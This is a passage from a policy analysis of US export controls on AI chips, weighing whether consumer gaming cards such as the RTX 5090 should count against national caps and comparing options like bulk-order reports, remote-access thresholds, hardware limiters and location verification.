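In Malaysia, data centres would crowd out gamers. CSIS cites a projection that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The 49,900 H100s allowed under the cap would draw 35 megawatts, or perhaps 70 with the rest of their servers and cooling, which is about 2 percent of the planned capacity. Validated companies would have their own allowances, but other companies could exhaust the cap within months. If gaming cards counted towards it, BIS would then have to refuse applications to supply Malaysian shops with RTX 5090s until 2028.

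### Keeping the tally

*Export Controls on AI Chips*, by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours fewer restrictions on technology companies, argued that exporters could hardly know whether a sale would take a country over its cap. It said the government would have to review and add up every sale by every company, including foreign ones. The paper was about a draft of the rule, and the final version dealt with part of this problem. Exporters had to file a separate application for each capped country and state the total TPP, and BIS's dashboard would show each country's running total. The worldwide licence requirement also covered chips made abroad with American technology.

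That system could work for accelerators, which fairly few companies buy in large batches. For gaming cards, BIS would first have to decide at what point to count them. Counting them when they ship to a national distributor would be easiest, but some of those cards will leave the country again. If a distributor in Singapore sent 500 RTX 5090s on to Indonesia, it would need another licence, and BIS would count the cards against Indonesia's cap as well. The regulations had no procedure for subtracting them from Singapore's total.

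The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a similar problem with unfinished chips that cross several borders during manufacture. In its hypothetical example, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP add 2.7 million to the totals of the countries they pass through. Shipments under the manufacturing exception did not count, as Perkins Coie notes, so this overcounting would have happened only where the exception was unavailable, for instance because BIS had not approved the chip's designer.

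The manufacturing exception also covered warehouse storage before delivery to the final user. BIS could use it to keep a regional distributor's stock out of Singapore's total, but would then have to count the cards when shops sold them, which would mean collecting records from thousands of shops.

Smuggling would distort the totals further. A card smuggled from a shop in Kuala Lumpur to a laboratory in China would stay on Malaysia's total permanently, so the countries with the most cards smuggled out would use up their allowances soonest, despite having fewer cards than were counted. A card bought in New York and carried to Mumbai in a suitcase would probably never be added to India's total.

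Second-hand sales would also be hard to count. The licence requirement applied to transfers within a country as well as exports, so without licence exception ACA, a gamer in São Paulo might need a licence to sell a used RTX 5090 to a neighbour, and BIS would count the card twice against Brazil's cap. BIS would surely exempt such sales, but it would then lose track of each card once its first owner sold it.

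The regulations also gave countries no way to subtract old cards from their totals, although a validated company did not have to count chips it had lost, broken or resold. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that even one-for-one replacements of failed chips could count when the exception for repairs was unavailable. Few gaming cards wear out within three years, so the lack of subtractions would matter little at first. If BIS extended the same running total for a decade, much of it would consist of discarded cards.

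Finished computers would have to count too, or distributors could avoid the cap by shipping gaming PCs instead of cards. The 2025 rule included computers that contained controlled chips. Exporters would therefore need to report the card in each model, and card names can be misleading. Nvidia's laptop RTX 5090 shares its name with the desktop card but has little more than half its TPP. Nvidia advertises the laptop chip at 1,824 "AI TOPS", which gives a TPP of 3,648. Laptops with this chip would not count under a threshold of 4,800, but they would under one set at the level of the RTX 5070. The estimates for India and Brazil leave laptops out.

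### Who gets the last of the allowance

ITIF asked what BIS would do if a country had a cap of 25,000 GPUs and three American companies each applied to ship 10,000. It also asked whether one company with a contract for all 25,000 would shut out the others before it had delivered anything. It would once BIS approved its application, because approved chips counted against the cap immediately. For the three competing companies, the regulations had no rule such as splitting the remainder or holding a lottery, so the outcome would depend on which application BIS approved first.

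The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that companies would apply early and ask for more than they needed, partly to block competitors. BIS had tried to prevent this by requiring a purchase order with each application and generally limiting the licence to the quantity ordered. But the order could be conditional on getting the licence, so a customer could reserve part of the cap with little risk.

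Counting gaming cards would make the queue for licences longer and harder to manage. Suppose India had 10 million TPP left under its cap, enough for 630 H100s or 1,490 RTX 5090s. A distributor that applied for 2,000 RTX 5090s ahead of Diwali would exceed that amount. BIS would have to refuse or reduce the order, and a laboratory that applied for accelerators a day later might get nothing. BIS would in effect be choosing between gamers and scientists in India, with no obvious basis for the choice.

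The small-order allowance would make this stranger, because it excluded sales through distributors. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to that exclusion even for data-centre equipment, arguing that the manufacturer usually knows the final customer anyway. Gaming cards nearly always pass through distributors, so the allowance would be almost useless for them. A company could import 1,700 H100s directly without using any of the cap, while a shop's ten RTX 5090s would count against it. A cap that included gaming cards would need a small-order allowance for shops, but one generous enough to be practical would exempt most gaming cards from the cap.

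### The case for counting

ITIF also argued that controlling GPUs makes little sense when a buyer can match a powerful system by using more of a weaker chip. ITIF had Chinese chips in mind, but the argument applies equally to gaming cards and is the best reason for counting them. If a country has reached its cap and gaming cards are still freely available, a determined company can keep building systems with them.

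An exemption might also change how manufacturers design gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says manufacturers normally have a reason to make gaming cards worse at large AI jobs, so that businesses buy the expensive accelerators. It warns that manufacturers could have a reason to make the cards better at those jobs if gaming cards became the only way to sell to Chinese AI companies. Customers in a country that had used up its cap would create a weaker version of this incentive, because Nvidia could still sell accelerators to validated companies there.

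Suppose a company in such a country wants the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. The number of RTX 5090s it needs depends on what it wants to match:

| To match 10,000 H100s in | RTX 5090s needed |
|---|---:|
| TPP | 23,600 |
| Memory | 25,000 |
| 16-bit training speed | 47,200 |

At the launch price of about $2,000, the 47,200 cards would cost $94 million, compared with at least $250 million for the H100s. At the American price in October 2026, the cards would cost $330 million. They would draw 27 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s, and the company would still struggle to train a large model on them. On the assumptions above, the purchase would take every flagship card sold in India for more than two years, so it would be conspicuous even without a national total.

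Smaller buyers would have little reason to buy gaming cards instead of data-centre chips, because each could use the small-order allowance. The allowance covered 1,700 H100s, and matching their training speed would take about 8,000 RTX 5090s. A buyer who wanted to hide Chinese ownership might still prefer gaming cards, since the allowance required a signed statement and a report to BIS, but counting the cards would not reveal who owned the company.

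In the estimate for India, gamers buy 60,000 flagship cards in three years, and counting those cards would use 51 percent of the country's cap. If one card in ten did AI work, those 6,000 cards would match about 1,270 H100s in training speed, which is less than one company could import in a year under the small-order allowance. BIS would be using half of India's cap to account for computing power worth 2.5 percent of it. The two percentages would match only if every card did AI work and computing power were measured in TPP rather than training speed.

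### How a fixed cap shrinks

CSIS calculated that a cap equal to 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, two newer Nvidia products, or about 6,400 of the chips current in 2027. The small-order allowance would shrink from 1,700 chips to fewer than 500 GB300s. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the total processing performance (TPP) of some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years.

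Fewer chips do not necessarily mean less computing power, because each new chip does more and the total TPP stays the same. But a country that filled its cap with B300s would get 36 percent less 16-bit training speed than it would from H100s, because the B300's high TPP comes from its very fast 4-bit mode. A fixed cap would also become a smaller share of the world's computing capacity as that capacity grew. If growth continued at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reported, the cap's share would fall by 85 percent in two years.

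Gaming cards would take up more of the cap with each generation, even if no more people bought them. A successor to the RTX 5090 with the average improvement would score about 10,500 TPP, and 20,000 of them would use 27 percent instead of 17 percent of India's cap in a year. Cards in the 80-class will probably cross 4,800 TPP in 2027. If they made up 5 percent of Indian sales, they would add about 250 million TPP a year, nearly a third of the cap.

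BIS could raise the cap to compensate, and had planned to review later years' allocations annually with the Defense, State and Energy Departments. ITIF expected countries to lobby for larger allocations, which would favour governments with something to offer Washington.

### Researchers in poorer countries

A university department in a poorer country is likely to buy gaming cards because it cannot afford anything else. Eight RTX 5090s cost about $16,000 at launch, less than a single H100. They would use only 0.007 percent of the national cap, but once other buyers had used up the rest, the country's shops could not restock.

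The 2025 rule did not restrict such buyers. A senior official gave universities as an example of buyers whose small orders would need no licence, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and ACA covered their gaming cards in any case. If BIS withdrew ACA, a large university could still order directly from an exporter under the small-order allowance and sign the statement. That would be much harder for a doctoral student or a three-person start-up that buys from a local shop.

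The poorest countries would be the least likely to reach the limit. A country that bought 50,000 desktop cards a year, in the same mix as India, would use about 17 percent of its cap in three years, even under the lower line. IDSA thought that most Tier 2 countries needed less computing power than the caps allowed. For these countries, the harm would come mainly from the paperwork, which might lead distributors to stop supplying a small market.

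Countries with many gamers and growing AI industries, such as India and Brazil, would reach the limit because every country got the same amount whatever its population. The Semiconductor Industry Association used India and Luxembourg as its example. The cap would allow one RTX 5090 for every six people in Luxembourg and one for every 12,400 in India.

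## Exemption, bulk-purchase rules and technical limits

BIS has several alternatives to licensing every powerful card. It could exempt consumer cards completely, check only large purchases, regulate the data centres that hold the cards, or require manufacturers to build limits into the hardware. Most of these options would change little for cards below the RTX 5090 and 4090, because the consumer exclusion already exempts those cards.

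### The case for exemption

Aarne and Petrie make the fullest argument for exempting consumer cards. They envisage an international agreement under which data-centre AI chips would carry a tamper-resistant processor that proves to other countries what the chips are doing. They argue that consumer cards would probably not need one, because governments would notice anyone using them on a large scale and too few exist for anyone to stockpile enough. Nobody could recall the cards already sold, either. Other treaty designers seem to have similar priorities. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found only one that included export controls on non-AI chips.

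Aarne and Petrie propose exempting consumer graphics cards only if governments make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any single buyer from stockpiling them. Even the exemption would therefore need a purchase check or a technical limit.

BIS could exempt the cards by deleting the 4,800 ceiling from the consumer exclusion. A distributor could then send RTX 5090s to Singapore without a licence and to China without notice, unless the buyer was on a restricted list or had military ties. BIS would have no applications to process, but it would also have no record of a suspicious order.

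### Would anyone notice a large user?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well governments could find hidden clusters of accelerators. They left out gaming cards, but most of their evidence also applies to those cards because it concerns heat and electricity. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers. It could fit into 2,000 square metres, and would look unusual from above because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

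One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt figure comes mainly from this small test. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a deliberately hidden site could be harder to find.

Gaming cards are easier to spot than accelerators because they use more electricity for the same work. Ten megawatts would power at most 17,400 RTX 5090s, which together match the training speed of about 3,700 H100s. The 67,000 cards needed for a three-month frontier training run would draw 38 megawatts, so Aarne and Petrie are probably right about users on that scale.

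They are less convincing about smaller users. A cluster of 5,000 RTX 5090s would draw 2.9 megawatts, well within the range where the satellite program failed, and would train models about as fast as 1,060 H100s. Electricity records would not be enough to identify AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish it from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is what 260 RTX 5090s would draw.

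Aarne and Petrie also rely on data-centre inspections. An international agreement would provide for these, but export controls do not let BIS inspect Chinese data centres at will.

### Are there too few cards, and is it too late?

The claim about stocks is weaker than it seems, because enough cards exist for a frontier run. If 2 percent of the 44 million desktop cards shipped in 2025 were flagships, as assumed earlier, manufacturers made nearly 890,000 flagships that year. A run of 10^26 operations would need 67,000, less than 8 percent of that supply. The difficulty would be buying that many unnoticed and making them work together. Aarne and Petrie themselves point out that a buyer becomes more obvious as its share of the supply grows.

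Their point about recall is stronger. They suggest a census of data-centre chips, which is realistic because a fairly small number of companies own most of these chips and keep records for export purposes. Nobody has such records for gaming cards. A restriction on new cards would leave a small group free to use the old ones.

Old cards become less useful as substitutes over time, however. Flagship scores have grown by an average of 57 percent per generation. At that rate, a restriction that began now would leave its targets with cards about 40 percent as fast as the newest ones after two generations. Collecting 5,000 matching second-hand cards would also be tedious. The existing stock therefore undermines controls on individuals much more than controls on large buyers.

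### If small amounts of computing power are dangerous

Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of computing power might turn out to threaten international security. Even then, they oppose restrictions on consumer cards because people would keep using old ones. Aarne and Petrie would instead rely on police and intelligence agencies with their own AI tools.

They also expect that malicious users with a few cards would be unlikely to get hold of a powerful model, because the special processors would protect its weights. That assumption fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a single card could run a dangerous open-weight model, exempting gaming cards would look reckless, but licensing new cards would come too late. The more useful decision would be whether to publish the weights.

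### Checks on bulk orders

A bulk-order rule would leave ordinary sales alone and require a seller to identify any customer who buys more than a set number of cards. If the limit were 100 RTX 5090s a year, the seller would record who owns any customer that exceeds it, where the cards will be and what they are for, and send BIS a report. BIS could intervene if something looked wrong, but the sale would not have to wait for a licence.

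The rule would have to cover only sales to final users, since every distributor buys in bulk. It would produce little paperwork. If a tenth of the 600,000 flagship cards sold outside the United States each year went to customers who bought 300 on average, BIS would get 200 reports a year. The tenth and the 300 are guesses, but even ten times as many reports would be manageable.

Cloud companies already offer a model for such checks. Ansari describes "know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, under which a provider verifies a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. A provider can also track each customer's total use and raise a warning when that total reaches a set fraction of the limit. Ansari considers these rules feasible in the near term. BIS's January 2026 policy in the Federal Register already requires recipients of advanced chips in China to carry out such screening.

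Cloud customers and card buyers can both evade controls by splitting up their purchases. A customer whom one cloud provider turns away can divide the work among several others, and a company that wants 5,000 cards can place 51 orders of fewer than 100 under different names. Sellers could share their customer lists to catch this, but competitors dislike doing that and privacy law may forbid it.

Front companies can also buy openly and pass a superficial check. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign organisations, over concerns that they were diverting advanced accelerators to China. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) describes a gap that could matter here if it extends to gaming cards. A report on each bulk order might expose such a company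 sooner, but only if BIS looked into its owners.

Random checks would make it harder to split orders. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to show that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. If officials check a fraction p of all cards, the chance that they pick at least one of a buyer's n cards is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If officials checked one card in 1,000 at random, a gamer with a single card would have a 0.1 percent chance of being picked. The chance would be 18 percent for a university with 200 cards and more than 99 percent for a company with 5,000, even if it bought them under many names. Covering 600,000 cards a year would take 600 checks.

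Interpreting the results would be harder than collecting them. About five of those 600 checks would turn up one of the company's 5,000 cards. If shops failed to trace 5% of honest buyers because of lost receipts or cash sales, about 30 checks on honest buyers would also fail. Officials would learn something only if the company's five cards came from the same few shops.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

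The November 2026 rule regulates computing power where people use it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the earlier freedom to rent out chips from abroad to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

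An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications case by case. The limit applies to the capacity those customers can use, so a much larger data centre can stay below it by renting them only a small part of its total.

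Morrison Foerster lists the products covered as those in 3A090, except separate high-bandwidth memory, and in 4A090, plus some related entries. That list answers most of the question about consumer cards:

| Chip | Covered by the rule? | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---:|
| B300 | Yes | 215 |
| H100 | Yes | 758 |
| RTX 5090 | Yes | 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | Yes | 2,271 |
| RTX 5080 | No, because of the consumer exclusion | 3,332 |

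The RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 therefore count even though they are consumer products. An exporter can supply thousands of RTX 5080s to such a data centre without a licence under this rule, as long as the exclusion applies to that card.

A data centre with both kinds of chip is a harder case. If it rents 700 H100s and 300 RTX 5080s to Chinese companies, the H100s come to 11.1 million TPP and the gaming cards bring the total to 12.2 million. The RTX 5080s need no licence, but if they count towards the "aggregate" total, the next H100 needs one. A cautious operator would include them. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on the threshold and how the total is calculated, and this would be a good example to include.

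The threshold is far below what a frontier model requires. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,790 RTX 5090s would take more than nine years to perform 10^26 operations. In three months, they could do about five times the computing of the Covenant-72B run. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover both serious work on medium-sized models and services that run finished models. Like the national cap, it is stricter on gaming cards than on H100s of the same training speed.

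BIS has used more generous limits for other customers. The small-order allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule let a single customer import about 4,000 RTX 5090s a year. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) described the allowance as being for amounts that "do not present significant national security risks".

An operator could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its chips among several sites. Three sites with 1,667 RTX 5090s apiece would each have 11.2 million TPP. The rule therefore combines the TPP of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that train one model together would probably count as linked, but sites that serve different customers might not. Training over the internet may not reach the threshold even when the sites are combined. The Covenant-72B run used an average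 of 17 sites with eight B200s each, or about 4.9 million TPP in total.

The rule also depends on what the seller knows. A shop that sells twenty cards to a stranger has no reason to suspect they are for a data centre. But the duty continues after the sale and applies to a later owner who starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements, which may give their governments a reason to investigate.

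The rule places no burden on gamers or most universities. Cloud companies have to find out who owns their customers, but there are few of these companies, and they already collect much of this information for billing.

### Controlling only the largest clusters

ITIF proposed a much higher threshold: the government would control "frontier" clusters of 100,000 to 400,000 GPUs instead of national totals. These clusters need specialist staff, cooling and constant maintenance, and some are visible from space. Few companies or countries can afford one, so officials could concentrate on a short list. The Semiconductor Industry Association similarly complained that the AI Diffusion Rule applied to mainstream products regardless of cluster size.

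This approach would practically exempt gaming cards. Matching the training speed of 100,000 H100s would take 472,000 RTX 5090s, more than half of a year's production under the assumption above. The cards alone would draw 270 megawatts.

It would also exclude much of what worries officials. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 1.58 billion TPP, twice the 2025 cap for a whole country and 132 times the remote-access threshold. A foreign army could build a cluster of 50,000 H100s and stay outside the control. The number of GPUs is also a poor unit for the limit, which would become looser with each generation. About 28,000 B300s have the same TPP as 100,000 H100s.

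ITIF also argues that computing power is a poor measure of a model's risk and that regulators should look at what a system can do. This is reasonable, but it counts against any threshold based on cluster size, including ITIF's own. A government also can't test a model's abilities when deciding on a chip shipment, because the model doesn't exist yet.

### Limits built into the card

In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in numbers large enough to train powerful AI models. An effective method might let BIS exempt the chips that used it. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines two designs. In a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small group of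 chips chosen in advance. With "offline licensing", a chip needs a renewable digital permit to keep working.

A fixed set seems to suit gaming cards, since hardly any gamer uses more than one. The manufacturer could give each card a secret key and program it to refuse fast connections with more than, say, three others.

Nvidia's standard driver already blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, but the Puro-2B team bypassed this block. A restriction in the chip itself would be harder to remove, but a card must also exchange data with the computer's main memory, and the computer can pass that data to any other machine. The card cannot easily distinguish game data from neural network data, so the manufacturer would have to slow all traffic in and out of the card to stop the exchange. Slowing traffic would barely hinder training methods in which each site computes for 20 minutes between exchanges,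 and it would not hinder 5,000 cards that each run a separate copy of a small model.

Nvidia has tried to restrict one use of a gaming card before. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved its speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, so that more cards would go to gamers. The chip, its firmware and the driver were supposed to check one another. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limiter, and in May 2022 a mining company, NiceHash, published software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. A government laboratory would have more money and time to break such a limiter than people seeking only mining profits.

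A limiter for AI would also need to detect AI work. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but this was in a cooperative computing centre where the software could monitor the network as well as the chips. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Games now run neural networks on the same tensor cores, so a limiter that mistook a game for AI work would affect paying customers.

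Aarne and Petrie mention a cheaper approach, encouraging manufacturers to sell most consumer chips in a restricted form, as console makers do. A small tax on general-purpose cards, or on fast networking, would give them a reason to do so. Gamers might accept restricted chips, but students, film editors and scientists use consumer cards for other work and would have to pay the tax.

### Metering and digital permits

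Offline licensing goes further, because it could limit how much work a chip does in total. In one design Ansari describes, up to 10,000 small security circuits on the chip count down an allowance and stop the chip when the allowance runs out. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5 percent of an H100 and about 1.3 percent of the smaller chip in an RTX 5070. Since they need so little space, the obstacle is making them secure.

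The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic on its links, and the RAND paper suggested adapting them. That would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent because the counters were designed to find faults and firmware can access them. Ansari's April 2026 assessment covers 20 hardware mechanisms and places secure metering among those that still require research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the technology and four more years for it to become widespread. If Nvidia started in early 2027, secure metering would be common between mid-2032 and 2035. By then the gaming flagship will probably have passed the H100's score.

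Ansari argues that such hardware need not be impossible to break if tampering leaves visible signs, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This is sensible for a data centre, which inspectors can visit, but it does not work for gaming cards, because nobody will examine the seals in millions of homes.

### Location verification

A location check would not restrict what a card can do. It would reveal that somebody had moved the card to a forbidden country. A server at a known place sends the card a random number, and the card signs it with its secret key and returns it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

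maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a card in Hong Kong would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 15 milliseconds proves that the card is closer than Hong Kong. A smuggler can add delay but not remove it, and a computer left behind in Singapore cannot answer for the card unless someone has extracted the card's key.

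A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a card's location. A gamer's card in Singapore could take 30 milliseconds to reply over a congested home connection and be mistaken for a smuggled one. The method also works poorly near borders, since northern Thailand is only a couple of hundred kilometres from China. A card without an internet connection sends no reply, so the check works only if somebody follows up on cards that don't reply or if cards stop working when they miss a check.

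Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of accelerator locations. Nvidia has developed optional location software for its data-centre chips, and the Chip Security Act would make such a function compulsory for the RTX 5090. Accelerators usually belong to companies with a fixed address and a reliable internet connection, but a gaming card may pass through three owners in five years without any of them giving Nvidia an address.

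A location check would detect cards smuggled from Malaysia to China and connected to the internet, but not cards in Malaysia that a Chinese customer used remotely.

### Security, privacy and ownership

If cards could be disabled remotely, a thief who obtained the signing keys or a hostile government that broke into the licensing servers might be able to shut down millions of computers at once. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about supposed security risks in the H20.

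Foreign buyers would also have to trust that the circuits did only what the American government said they did. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They favour open designs that several countries have reviewed together, and warn that commercial chip makers tend to compromise on security testing to release products quickly. An international review could take years, while Nvidia replaces its gaming cards about every two years.

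Location checks raise a privacy problem even if they are accurate only to a few hundred kilometres. Each reply would link a particular card to an internet address and a time, and a shop that had recorded the buyer's identity could supply the name. A government could use these records to track a journalist or a dissident. This is much less of a concern for data centres, whose addresses are seldom secret.

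The most direct objection to a permit system concerns ownership. Someone who pays thousands of dollars for a card expects it to work without anyone's permission, even after they move abroad or sell it second-hand. Under a permit system, the card could stop working if the company closed its servers or the government changed its rules. Foreign gamers would also have a reason to prefer a slower Chinese card that needs no permit.

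### The options compared

The table rates each option on its own, without the licences that the law already requires. All the buyers want RTX 5090s. The front company is in Malaysia and secretly works for a Chinese laboratory, which will either use the cards remotely or have them smuggled into China. The front company's 5,000 cards total 33.5 million TPP, compared with 1.3 million for the university's 200.

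| Option | Gamer buying one card | University buying 200 | Front company buying 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright exemption | No burden | No burden | Very weak: no record of the purchase, and the site is too small for satellites to find reliably |
| Reports on orders of 100 or more | No burden | Light: one form | Fair if it buys openly, weak if it uses 51 names |
| Random checks on one card in 1,000 | Almost none | Light: an 18 percent chance of a check | Fair: a check is almost certain, but hard to tell from an honest buyer's lost receipt |
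| 12 million TPP threshold | No burden | No burden | Fair for remote use at one site, weak if it uses three unlinked sites |
| Control of frontier clusters only | No burden | No burden | None: far below 100,000 GPUs |
| Limits on links and group size | Light | Heavy if it trains models across many cards | Weak: slows some training, but not small models that run on one card |
| Location verification | Moderate: online checks and some false alarms | Light: fixed address and good connection | Good if smuggled cards must check in, none if they stay in Malaysia |
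| Metering with digital permits | Heavy: the card can stop working | Moderate: permits for 200 cards | Potentially strong, but unlikely to be common before 2032 |
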